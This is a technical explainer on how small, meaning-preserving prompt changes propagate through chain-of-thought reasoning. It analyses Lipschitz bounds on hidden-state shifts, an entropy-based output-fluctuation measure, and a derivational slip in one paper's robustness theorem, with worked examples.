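# How small prompt changes propagate through chain-of-thought reasoning, and whether longer reasoning removes their effect

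## Chain of thought, small prompt changes and how stability is measured

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. It helps with problems that take several steps, and most current models produce it by default. But the answer can also depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the problem, such as a misspelt word, a different layout or a reworded instruction. Researchers study how the effect of such a change spreads through the reasoning and how much of it remains at the end. A longer chain could reduce the effect, because the model has more text in which to recover from a bad start, or increase it, because each step builds on the one before and an early error can affect more steps.

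### From prompt to answer

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe its use as a loop. Software joins the user's question to any standing instructions and splits the result into tokens. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token's meaning. The network's layers process the embeddings and output a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, often the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a special end marker. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" is appended, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

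Hidden states are the vectors that the network computes between the embeddings and the probabilities. The standard architecture is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, picture as a row of columns, one per token. Each column turns an input vector x, layer by layer, into an output vector h of the same length. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. The last token's output vector can therefore reflect the whole text, and the network computes the next-token probabilities from it.

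With chain of thought, the model generates text in the same way but writes more tokens before the answer, and each one becomes input for the next. Jurafsky and Martin give a word problem about a man who feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and half a cup every afternoon through December, January and February. The written solution adds up the days (31 + 31 + 28 = 90), works out that he uses one cup a day, and multiplies to get 90 cups. A model that has written "90 days" has those words as input when it multiplies.

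A change in the prompt can therefore affect the answer in two ways. The network rereads the changed words each time it generates a token, and it also rereads its reasoning so far, which those words may have altered. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the reasoning text as the state of a computation, meaning the information later steps need to continue, rather than a log of how earlier steps were carried out. On this view, altering the state changes the rest of the computation. For example, if the chain gives February 29 days, the multiplication starts from 91.

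### Kinds of prompt change

Herman's problem is enough to show the usual kinds of change.

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original problem | 90 cups |
| Typing error | "Feburary" | 90 cups |
| Rewording | "What is the total amount of seed, in cups?" | 90 cups |
| Reordering | The question first, the facts after it | 90 cups |
| Formatting | Each fact on its own line, extra spaces | 90 cups |
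| Irrelevant sentence | "Herman's neighbour owns three cats." | 90 cups |
| Different instruction | "Reason step by step" for "Be brief" | 90 cups |
| Altered quantity | A third of a cup at each feeding | 60 cups |

All but the last of these changes preserve meaning, so the correct answer stays the same and the model's answer should too. The last change should alter the model's answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. They applied typing errors, padding, added context and paraphrases to well-known benchmarks, then had a language model check samples of the results and three human experts label the riskier edits. The crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

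Both sorts of change are useful in testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a widely used method called CheckList, distinguishes invariance tests, where the prediction should not change, from directional tests, where it should change in a known way. Neither needs a list of correct answers. *MAWILE* (2026) applies both kinds of test to language models that grade other models' work. An invariance test alone is easy to cheat. A program that replies "90 cups" to everything would never change its answer, so it would pass every row of the table except the last.

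The distinction also matters for the theory, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the correct answer. Replacing "1/2" with "1/3" alters one character in each place and changes the answer, while a complete rewording alters almost every token and leaves the answer the same. A theory that measures edits only by size cannot distinguish these two kinds. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which the coming sections examine in detail, covers both in its theory. Its example of a change too large for any amount of reasoning to undo is turning a numerical problem into a coding problem, where it would be a mistake for a model to give the old answer.

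Meaning-preserving changes differ in how much they lower accuracy. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) lists paraphrasing, letter case, separators, spacing and the order of answer options among the simple changes that earlier studies found to shift accuracy by large amounts. Romanou and colleagues looked for the worst variant within each group of changes and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, lost 6.5 percentage points to word-level noise such as typing errors and only 0.4 to paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases, which a language model wrote, may have made the questions easier by standardizing their wording. The prompts asked for only the letter of the answer, so the figures describe sensitivity to prompts in general, not chain of thought in particular.

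Some added sentences are more distracting than others. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) cites tests that used sentences related to the topic but irrelevant to the logic, which are harder to ignore than unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues varied the instructions instead, testing a model on each question with every prompt that three automatic prompt-improvement methods (TextGrad, OPRO and CFPO) had generated during optimization. Such changes in instructions can affect how a model approaches a problem, including how long it reasons, so these experiments test something rather different from the effect of typos.

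Almost any edit to a prompt changes something in the model's response, so the effect of a single edit is hard to interpret on its own. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends pairing each targeted change with a baseline change to the same prompt and testing whether the targeted change has the larger effect.

### Measuring a difference between vectors

To tell whether a change grows or shrinks, we measure its norm. The norm of a vector, written with double bars, is its length, so ‖(3, 4)‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5. If the original prompt has the embedding x = (3, 4) and the changed prompt has (3, 4.1), the perturbation δ is the difference (0, 0.1), and its norm is 0.1.

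Wang and colleagues simplify the model so that such differences can be analyzed. A single vector x represents the whole prompt, a vector h, the hidden state, represents the reasoning so far, and a function f carries out one reasoning step. The first step computes h₁ = f(0, x), the second computes h₂ = f(h₁, x), and so on up to step K. Every step takes the prompt as input, as in a real model. The hidden-state shift, ε, is the distance between the hidden states produced by the original prompt and the changed one.

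How fast ε can grow depends on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the most by which a function can multiply a difference between two inputs. The function 3h turns a difference of 0.1 into 0.3, so its constant is 3. A reasoning step has two inputs and needs two constants, γ for the hidden state and C for the prompt:

‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖

The subscripts here mark any two inputs, not steps. For example, if f(h, x) = 0.5h + 2x, with plain numbers in place of vectors, then γ is 0.5 and C is 2. When γ is below 1, the step is a contraction, and existing differences in the hidden state shrink toward zero. With γ = 0.5, a difference of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. But the prompt differs by the same δ at every step, and each step can add up to C times δ to the difference in the hidden state.

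The constants are upper bounds, so a function that is nearly flat everywhere but steep in one spot has a large constant even though it shrinks most differences. A γ below 1 therefore guarantees that differences in h shrink, but we can't tell from a γ above 1 whether they shrink or grow for a particular prompt. Wang and colleagues use the two constants to derive a bound on the hidden-state shift after K steps, discussed in the next section.

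### Measuring disagreement between answers

Users see answers and not hidden states, and experiments mostly count answers. Wang and colleagues put the same question to a model under M different prompts and compute the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of how spread out they are. They then divide by the largest value it can take:

OF = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ M

Here pᵢ is the share of prompts that led to the i-th distinct answer. This is the output fluctuation, or OF. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when no two do. (Wang and colleagues also use the words "output fluctuation" for ε, but the two are different quantities, and from here on the term means only the measured disagreement.)

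Qwen3-8b answered questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, under 13 different prompts. Suppose that on one question 10 of the prompts led to one answer, 2 to a second and 1 to a third. The shares are 0.769, 0.154 and 0.077, and they contribute 0.291, 0.415 and 0.285 bits, for a total entropy of 0.991 bits. Dividing this by log₂ 13, which is 3.700, gives an output fluctuation of about 0.27. If only one of the 13 answers had differed from the rest, the output fluctuation would have been 0.11.

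The score is comparable across different numbers of prompts only at its two extremes, although Wang and colleagues call it directly comparable. Doubling the case above to 26 prompts, split 20, 4 and 2, leaves the entropy at 0.991 bits but raises the divisor to log₂ 26 = 4.70, so the score drops to 0.21 even though the proportions are unchanged. This matters in practice because Wang and colleagues' prompt counts range from 11 to 29, depending on model and dataset. Multiple choice also limits the score. Four options allow at most 2 bits of entropy, so with 16 prompts the score cannot exceed 2/4 = 0.5 as long as every reply is one of the four letters. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, avoid both effects by dividing their entropy measure by the logarithm of the number of possible classes. That works for classification but not for open questions, which have no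 fixed list of answers.

Another weakness of the formula is that it counts distinct strings, so it treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers unless the software first converts them to a common form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that rigid scoring accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one science benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when a second language model judged whether each reply had the correct meaning. On MATH, where their software already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed.

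Average accuracy can stay the same, however, while individual answers change. If a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one prompt, and only the second with another, it scores 50% both times. *POSIX* (2024) describes a common measure called performance spread, the gap between the best and worst average scores across templates, which would be zero in this case. In the human-checked part of the study by Hua and colleagues, 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the other 27% changed between right and wrong when only the wording of the prompt changed.

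Output fluctuation has the opposite limitation, since it doesn't take into account which answer is correct. In the 13-prompt case, the answer given by 10 prompts may be correct, for an accuracy of 77%, or the answer given by 2 may be correct, for an accuracy of 15%. The fluctuation score is 0.27 in both cases. Errica and colleagues found that Llama 3 was more consistent across 30 rewordings on a task it did worse. It varied less when it sorted scientific texts into seven fields (0.043 on their scale) than when it sorted questions into six types (0.127), but its correctness score was 0.627 on the scientific texts and 0.848 on the questions.

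### A shifted vector and a changed answer

The hidden state can also shift by some amount ε without changing the output. Suppose a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at probability 0.44 and "the" at 0.33, and always picks the likelier word. If a prompt change moves these probabilities to 0.41 and 0.36, the hidden state has shifted but the model still picks "all". A change to 0.38 and 0.39 makes it pick "the" instead, which then becomes part of the text it reads when choosing every later word. Wang and colleagues account for this with a tolerance R, the largest hidden-state shift that leaves the result acceptable.

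A small change to a prompt nearly always changes the model's hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different token sequences almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token of a standard transformer, outside special cases such as coarse rounding of the numbers. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a state. The theorem should also hold when reasoning text follows the prompt, because a typo in the prompt still makes the whole sequence different. It sets no minimum distance between the two states, so the difference may be far too small to affect any choice of word.

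Does the effect of a small prompt change shrink as the reasoning gets longer, and if so, can it reach zero? Both questions recur in the rest of the subject, and the result for a model's hidden states can differ from the result for the answers people read.

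## A bound on how far a prompt change can move the result

Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect of a prompt change shrinks as the reasoning gets longer but never reaches zero. They base both conclusions on an upper bound on how far the hidden state can shift after K steps. Despite a minor error in the proof, the bound holds in the model as they define it. But the first conclusion does not follow, because the bound rises with each step and then levels off.

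### The model

The first reasoning step computes h₁ = f(0, x), and every later one computes hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x). To study a prompt change, we run the chain again with x + δ in place of x, giving hidden states h′₁, h′₂ and so on. The hidden-state shift after k steps is εₖ = ‖h′ₖ − hₖ‖. Both runs start from the same zero vector, so ε₀ = 0, which determines the direction of the bound.

Wang and colleagues show in an appendix that a whole prompt can be packed into one vector without losing information. They place the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens end to end and fill the unused positions, up to a maximum length, with a padding vector. The drawback is that the size of δ then depends heavily on where an edit falls. Adding a word near the start of the prompt shifts every later token, so nearly every entry of x changes and ‖δ‖ is large, even though a reader would barely notice the edit. Replacing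 "1/2" with "1/3" leaves all the other positions unchanged.

The remaining assumption is the Lipschitz condition from the previous section. Its constants γ and C must hold for every pair of hidden states and every pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues justify the condition by noting that the outputs of current models usually change in a stable way and that other theoretical work assumes the same. The condition excludes sudden jumps, so it doesn't cover cases where a tiny shift makes a model write "the" instead of "all".

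### From one step to K steps

At step k the two runs differ in both inputs of f. We can separate the two differences by changing one input at a time:

εₖ = ‖f(h′ₖ₋₁, x + δ) − f(hₖ₋₁, x)‖

≤ ‖f(h′ₖ₋₁, x + δ) − f(hₖ₋₁, x + δ)‖ + ‖f(hₖ₋₁, x + δ) − f(hₖ₋₁, x)‖

≤ γ‖h′ₖ₋₁ − hₖ₋₁‖ + C‖δ‖

= γεₖ₋₁ + C‖δ‖

The first line defines the shift. The second applies the triangle inequality, with the output for the old hidden state and the new prompt as the intermediate point. This gives two distances. Only the hidden state differs in the first, so γ limits it, and only the prompt differs in the second, so C limits it.

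Applying this inequality repeatedly gives a bound for a chain of any length:

ε₁ ≤ γε₀ + C‖δ‖

ε₂ ≤ γ²ε₀ + (1 + γ)C‖δ‖

ε₃ ≤ γ³ε₀ + (1 + γ + γ²)C‖δ‖

After K steps the bracket holds the sum 1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1). Call it S. Multiplying S by γ moves every term up one power, so S − γS leaves only 1 − γ^K, and S = (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) whenever γ is not exactly 1. Therefore

ε_K ≤ γ^K ε₀ + C‖δ‖(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)

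and since ε₀ = 0, only the second term remains.

In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues describe two routes by which a prompt change reaches the result. It changes the hidden state, and each step multiplies the existing difference there by γ. The prompt itself also stays different throughout, which adds at most C‖δ‖ each time the model reads it. If γ = 0.5, C = 1 and ‖δ‖ = 0.1, the prompt adds at most 0.1 at each of the first three steps. By the end of the third step, the maximum contribution from the first step has halved twice, to 0.025, and the maximum from the second has halved once, to 0.05. The maximum from the third is still 0.1 because no later step has acted on it, so the total is at most 0.175.

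A contraction therefore shrinks the effect carried forward from earlier steps, but the changed prompt also affects each new step directly because the model rereads it. If the model read the prompt only at the first step and then worked from its hidden state alone, this direct effect would end after that step. The shift would then be at most 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and a long enough chain would remove it almost completely.

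### Theorem 1 and the tolerable radius

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 has a slightly different form from the bound just derived:

ε_K ≤ (Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ))‖δ‖

They define A as the largest possible value of ε₁/‖δ‖, which is the most by which the first step can magnify a prompt change.

They then turn the bound around to ask how large a prompt change the model can tolerate. If the right-hand side of Theorem 1 is at most the tolerance R, the shift is too, which is the case when

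‖δ‖ ≤ R / (Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ))

The right-hand side is the tolerable radius. Under the assumptions, any perturbation within this radius is harmless, but a larger one may be harmless too, because γ and C describe only the worst case.

Some of the conclusions Wang and colleagues draw from these formulas are clearly correct. The bound is proportional to ‖δ‖, so halving the perturbation halves the largest shift it can cause. Larger values of γ or C raise the bound and shrink the radius, while a larger tolerance R increases the radius.

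### Whether the bound falls with more steps

Wang and colleagues assume that γ is below 1, so that the shift settles at a fixed value as the number of steps, K, grows. They conclude that the bound decreases with K, but a quantity can also rise toward the value it settles at. A larger K makes γ^K smaller, which shrinks the first term of Theorem 1 and increases the second, so the bound decreases only if the first term shrinks by more than the second grows.

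Collecting everything that contains γ^K gives the answer. This rearrangement is not in the paper, though it needs nothing beyond the paper's own definitions:

Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) = C/(1 − γ) + (A − C/(1 − γ))γ^K

The term C/(1 − γ) is the same for every K, and the rest of the bound shrinks toward zero as K grows. If A is greater than C/(1 − γ), the bracket is positive and the bound falls toward C/(1 − γ), but if A is smaller, the bracket is negative and the bound rises toward it.

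The equation h₁ = f(0, x) decides which case applies. After one step the two hidden states are f(0, x + δ) and f(0, x), which have the same first input, so the Lipschitz condition gives

ε₁ ≤ γ × 0 + C‖δ‖ = C‖δ‖

Hence A is at most C. For any γ between 0 and 1, C is less than C/(1 − γ), so A is less than C/(1 − γ) too, and the bound rises with every step. (At γ = 0 exactly, each step ignores the previous hidden state and the bound is C‖δ‖ at every length.)

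The following table uses γ = 0.5, C = 1 and ‖δ‖ = 0.1. In the last column, the two runs start from different hidden states, which Wang and colleagues' model does not allow.

| Steps | Bound from equal hidden states | Theorem 1 as printed, with A = 1 | Bound from an initial difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.1875 | 0.2375 |
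| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.1938 | 0.2188 |
| 8 | 0.1992 | 0.1996 | 0.2012 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second and fourth columns, each further step halves the bound and then adds 0.1, so the bound moves toward 0.2 whether it starts above or below it.

The bound in the second column is the smallest that γ and C alone can guarantee, so a more careful derivation from the same constants would not remove the rise. A simple function reaches the bound exactly. Let f(h, x) = 0.5h + x, with plain numbers in place of vectors, and compare the prompts x = 1 and x = 1.1. The first gives the hidden states 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the second gives 1.1, 1.65 and 1.925. The differences are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, which equal the values of the bound. For any other constants, the function γh + Cx reaches the bound in the same way.

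The tolerable radius shrinks as the bound grows. Suppose R = 0.3. With the second column's bound, the radius is 0.3 for one step, 0.2 for two and 0.171 for three, and it approaches 0.15 as steps are added. The guarantee therefore covers a perturbation of size 0.18 in a chain of one or two steps but not in a longer one. Wang and colleagues describe the opposite relation in their abstract, writing both in the paper and on the ICLR poster page that the tolerable perturbation is "positively correlated" with the number of steps.

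*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) independently finds the same pattern in a related problem. It splits a problem into smaller questions and compares two chains, one that continues from the model's answers and one that continues from the correct answers. Both start from the same prompt, but each answer the model gives can add a new error. Here p is the largest factor by which a difference can be multiplied when the model answers one question and the chain forms the next. If forming the next question doesn't enlarge differences, the bound on the accumulated error over K steps is proportional to (1 − p^(K−1))/(1 − p) when p is not 1. With p = 0.5, this expression equals 1 for two steps, 1.5 for three and 1.75 for four, the same sequence as above. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a chain can reach this bound. They study the model's own mistakes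 rather than edited prompts, but in both problems the difference starts at zero and each step can add to it.

No published review or reply appears to have addressed the direction of Wang and colleagues' bound. The ICLR 2026 paper lists as its first finding that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a prompt change, citing Theorem 1 as evidence, and the conference slides repeat the claim. Wang and colleagues also use this finding to suggest that stronger models answer more consistently partly because they reason in more steps, which would tighten the bound. They recommend longer, more structured chains to steady a model's output. Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect longer chains to have that effect, though they may well have it in practice, and the paper's experiments provide separate evidence on the question.

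### The slip in the printed proof

The proof in Wang and colleagues' appendix arrives correctly at

ε_K ≤ γ^K ε₀ + C‖δ‖(1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1))

and in a later line writes ε₁ where ε₀ had stood, leaving the exponent K unchanged. No step of the argument justifies the replacement. Starting from ε₁ leaves only K − 1 further steps, so both exponents should drop by one:

ε_K ≤ (Aγ^(K−1) + C(1 − γ^(K−1))/(1 − γ))‖δ‖

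The printed formula therefore gives this bound for a chain one step longer, so when A = 1, each value in the third column of the table equals the second-column value for a chain with one more step.

Theorem 1 is still true in the model as defined, but its bound is a little looser than necessary. Starting from ε₀ = 0 gives the coefficient C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ), and Theorem 1 adds the nonnegative term Aγ^K. In the example, this term is 0.05 after one step and less than 0.001 after eight. The full coefficient decreases with K only if A exceeds C/(1 − γ), which the starting point excludes.

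The slip would matter when the bound falls. Suppose the first step could somehow turn a perturbation of 0.1 into a shift of 0.5, so that A = 5. For K = 1, the printed formula then gives (5 × 0.5 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.35, which is less than the assumed shift of 0.5. So with A defined by the first step, Theorem 1 is valid when the bound rises but can fail when it falls, and Wang and colleagues' interpretation depends on the bound falling.

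Another small misprint in the main text gives the prompt's contribution as a sum from Cγ to Cγ^K. The closed form next to it is for the sum from C to Cγ^(K−1), which the appendix uses. The appendix is correct, because the latest reading of the prompt is not multiplied by γ. For γ = 0.5, C = 1 and three steps, the misprinted sum is 0.875 and the correct one is 1.75.

### What would make it fall

Theorem 1 would be correct as printed, and would support Wang and colleagues' conclusion, if A were the difference before the first reasoning step. Their later version of the bound, for linear self-attention, does define A this way. But with h₁ = f(0, x), that difference is zero.

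The model could instead form a hidden state from the prompt before it begins to reason. This is arguably closer to real models, which process the whole prompt before they write anything. The two runs would then start reasoning from different hidden states, and the bound would fall over the course of the reasoning if that initial difference were larger than the level at which the shift settles. In the last column of the table, the bound falls from an initial difference of 0.5 to 0.35, 0.275 and 0.2375, approaching 0.2.

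The required initial difference increases with γ. Reading the prompt has to magnify the perturbation by a factor of more than C/(1 − γ). With C = 1, this threshold is 2 when γ = 0.5 and 10 when γ = 0.9. Wang and colleagues estimated γ from data and report values below 1, but they give no estimates of A or C, so we can't tell from their figures whether real models are above or below the threshold.

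The actual shift can also fall while the bound rises. For example, f(h, x) = −0.5h + x has the same constants as before, γ = 0.5 and C = 1, since a Lipschitz constant ignores the sign. A prompt difference of 0.1 makes the hidden states differ by 0.1 after the first step. At the second step, the earlier difference is halved and changes sign, so the new difference is −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05. The next values are 0.075 and 0.0625, and the shift settles near 0.067. Every chain longer than one step therefore ends with a smaller shift than a single step does. The bound still rises to 0.15 after two steps and 0.175 after three, because it adds the contributions as if they all had the same sign.

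A model that checks its work could behave like this, with later steps counteracting an early misreading. Showing that it does would require a theory of the direction in which each step moves the hidden state, but the two constants describe only sizes.

### When a step does not shrink differences

At γ = 1 the closed form divides by zero, but the sum itself equals K, so the bound is KC‖δ‖ and grows by C‖δ‖ at every step. When γ is above 1, each step can magnify the existing difference as well as add a new one, so the bound grows exponentially. The table again uses C = 1, ‖δ‖ = 0.1 and equal hidden states at the start.

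| Steps | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 5.73 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 1.00 | none | none |

Over a short chain, a γ just below 1 and a γ just above it give similar bounds. After five steps, the bound is 0.41 for γ = 0.9 and 0.61 for γ = 1.1. Even with γ = 0.9, the bound is still rising noticeably at step 20, so the bound for a contraction can take many steps to level off.

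When γ is above 1, a fixed tolerance R limits the length of the chain. Solving the bound for K shows that the shift is certain to stay within R as long as

K ≤ ln(1 + R(γ − 1)/(C‖δ‖)) / ln γ

For γ = 2, C = 1, R = 1 and ‖δ‖ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.46, which allows three steps. A perturbation ten times smaller allows only six. The number of steps grows only logarithmically as the perturbation shrinks, because with γ = 2 the possible shift roughly doubles at each step.

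Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, derive a limit of almost the same form for random noise. In their model, each step magnifies the existing error by a factor ρ and adds new noise with variance σ². They consider a ρ above 1 typical of complex tasks, and they estimate the longest useful chain as

N* ≈ ln(1 + Ψ(ρ² − 1)/σ²) / (2 ln ρ)

where Ψ is the largest error variance that still leaves the reasoning sound. The squares appear because the formula tracks variances instead of distances. Li and colleagues describe N* as inversely proportional to the noise level, but their formula makes the dependence logarithmic, so cutting the noise lengthens the chain much less than proportion would suggest. They also treat N* as the point beyond which consistent reasoning is impossible without outside correction. The corresponding limit from Wang and colleagues' bound marks only where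 the guarantee runs out.

The effect of a changed prompt can also accumulate faster than random noise. Independent errors partly cancel, so at a growth factor of exactly 1 their combined size typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10 times its one-step size after 100 steps. A changed prompt can push the hidden state in the same direction every time the model reads it, so the shift after 100 steps can be 100 times its one-step size.

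*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the growth factor the same decisive role. It expresses the factor as a product of the norms of Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in a step's input changes its output.

Whether γ can be below 1 depends on what the hidden state h contains. Suppose h is the complete reasoning text so far, stored as a long vector with one position per token. Each reasoning step copies the old text and adds to it, so any difference between two such records remains. The distance between them therefore cannot shrink, and γ is at least 1. Wang and colleagues suggest reading h as the vector from the model's last layer, which can lose earlier differences. But a transformer computes its next step from more than that vector and the prompt, because attention also uses what the model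 computed for every earlier token of the reasoning. For γ to be below 1 in their model, h has to be a summary that discards some of the past but still contains everything required to compute the next step.

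## What remains after an unlimited number of steps

Wang and colleagues' other main conclusion is that no amount of reasoning can remove the effect of a prompt change. Their formula doesn't establish this, because it gives only an upper limit on the effect that remains. The conclusion is true for some reasoning steps and false for others, depending on how the step responds to the prompt once the reasoning has settled.

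### The limit of the bound

For γ below 1, the bound levels off at C‖δ‖/(1 − γ), so the tolerable radius approaches

R(1 − γ)/C

The slip in the printed proof does no harm here, since the misplaced term vanishes in the limit.

Wang and colleagues argue that if the perturbation is larger than this radius, the model cannot eliminate the resulting fluctuation even with infinitely many steps. But the radius comes from an upper bound, which only limits how large the effect can be, so a larger perturbation may still leave no effect. Proving that some effect must remain would require a lower bound.

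### Where the hidden state settles

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, if a step is a contraction, repeating it with the same prompt x makes the hidden state converge to a single value h*, whatever the starting point. This value is called a fixed point because another step leaves it unchanged, so h* = f(h*, x). The changed prompt x′ = x + δ has its own fixed point, h*′. The distance between the two fixed points, ε∞, is the shift that remains after an unlimited number of steps.

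We can split this difference as in the derivation of the bound:

h*′ − h* = [f(h*′, x′) − f(h*, x′)] + [f(h*, x′) − f(h*, x)]

The length of the first bracket is at most γε∞. Call the length of the second bracket b. It measures how far a single step moves a settled hidden state when only the prompt changes. The triangle inequality gives ε∞ ≤ γε∞ + b and also b ≤ ε∞ + γε∞, so

b/(1 + γ) ≤ ε∞ ≤ b/(1 − γ)

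The right-hand side implies the old bound, because b is at most C‖δ‖, and shows that no shift remains when b is zero. Wang and colleagues' argument lacks the left-hand side, which shows that some shift remains whenever b is above zero. With γ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the shift must lie between 0.067 and 0.2. The step 0.5h + x from the previous section gives the upper limit, and −0.5h + x gives the lower.

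For a smooth step and a very small perturbation, calculus gives the shift exactly. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, derives it for networks that apply the same layers over and over. Differentiating h* = f(h*, x) with respect to the prompt gives

dh*/dx = (∂f/∂h)(dh*/dx) + ∂f/∂x

and solving for the sensitivity gives

dh*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂h)^(−1) ∂f/∂x

Here ∂f/∂h and ∂f/∂x are the step's Jacobians at the fixed point, and I is the identity matrix. Labovich proves that the sensitivity after T steps converges to this value if the hidden state converges and every eigenvalue of ∂f/∂h has absolute value below 1. An inverse matrix never maps a nonzero vector to zero, so a small prompt change has no first-order effect on the fixed point only if ∂f/∂x maps the change to zero, which means the step ignores it.

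### Three steps with different limits

The step f(h, x) = γh + Cx, which reaches the bound at every length, also reaches it in the limit. Its fixed point is Cx/(1 − γ), so a perturbation δ shifts it by exactly C|δ|/(1 − γ). Wang and colleagues are therefore right about this step, since every perturbation leaves a permanent shift, and any perturbation above the limiting radius leaves one larger than R. The change also persists in least-squares regression, a more realistic case, because the method converges to the solution for the altered data.

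Longer reasoning can also remove the effect completely. Let f(h, x) = 2 − 0.5x(2 − h), for prompts between 0 and 1.2 and hidden states between 0 and 2. On these ranges, γ is 0.6 and C is 1. If h = 2, the step returns 2 for every prompt, so all prompts share a fixed point and b is zero. The hidden states for x = 1 and x = 1.1 still differ by 0.1 after one step, 0.105 after two, 0.083 after three and 0.003 after ten, while the bound rises toward 0.25. If x represents the wording of a problem whose answer is 2, we would want a reasoning model to behave this way.

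A step that rounds the prompt before using it can prevent a small change from having any effect. Ordinary rounding jumps at points such as 1.5 and so has no Lipschitz constant, but a steep ramp can replace each jump. Let q(x) equal the nearest whole number when x is within 0.4 of it, and rise in a straight line across the gaps, for instance from 1 to 2 as x goes from 1.4 to 1.6. The ramp has slope 5, so the step f(h, x) = 0.5h + q(x) has C = 5.

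| Prompts | Values of q | Fixed points | Final shift | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.45 and 1.55 | 1.25 and 1.75 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows use a perturbation of 0.1. With R = 0.3, the limiting radius is only 0.03, although a prompt of exactly 1 can absorb any perturbation up to 0.4. Choosing a token is also a kind of rounding, applied to the model's output instead of its prompt.

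### A lasting shift and an unchanged answer

Even a permanent shift leaves the answer unchanged if it stays within the tolerance R. R depends on how close the hidden state is to the boundary between two answers.

Suppose each step of a model's reasoning replaces h with 0.5h + x, and the model answers "yes" if the final h is above a cutoff. The prompt x is again either 1 or 1.1.

| Steps | Hidden states | Shift | Answers, cutoff 1.6 | Answers, cutoff 2.1 |
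|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 and 1.65 | 0.15 | no, yes | no, no |
| 3 | 1.75 and 1.925 | 0.175 | yes, yes | no, no |
| 5 | 1.94 and 2.13 | 0.19 | yes, yes | no, yes |
| Limit | 2 and 2.2 | 0.2 | yes, yes | no, yes |

The shift grows throughout. With a cutoff of 1.6, the third step still ends the disagreement permanently, because both hidden states have then passed the cutoff. With a cutoff of 2.1, the answers agree for four steps and differ from the fifth onward. Longer reasoning can therefore make answers more consistent even as the hidden states move further apart, so a fall in output fluctuation is not evidence that ε has fallen.

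### Forgetting the prompt

As the previous section showed, a contraction that receives the prompt only at the first step makes a perturbation disappear, but it also removes the differences between prompts that ask different questions. If each later step halves the hidden state, the prompts 1 and 1,000 both converge to 0, and their difference of 999 falls below one millionth after 30 halvings.

Labovich proves a general version of this. In a network that doesn't re-read its input, the sensitivity of the final state to the input shrinks to zero exponentially whenever the state converges to a fixed point that attracts nearby states. The network can still have several fixed points, and the input determines which one it reaches. A multiple-choice solver, for example, might have one for each letter. A small prompt change would then have no lasting effect unless it moved the starting state into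 a region that leads to a different fixed point. The drawback is that the possible end states are set in advance. Labovich shows that, under a mild technical condition, they are isolated points for almost all parameter values, so the final state can't vary gradually with the input.

In practice this worked poorly. Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums. In a prefix-sum problem, the network receives a string of bits and must determine, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, the networks that did not re-read the input solved none of the 512-bit test problems in any configuration. They did better on chess and sudoku, where the test inputs were the same size as the training inputs.

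### Networks that re-read the problem

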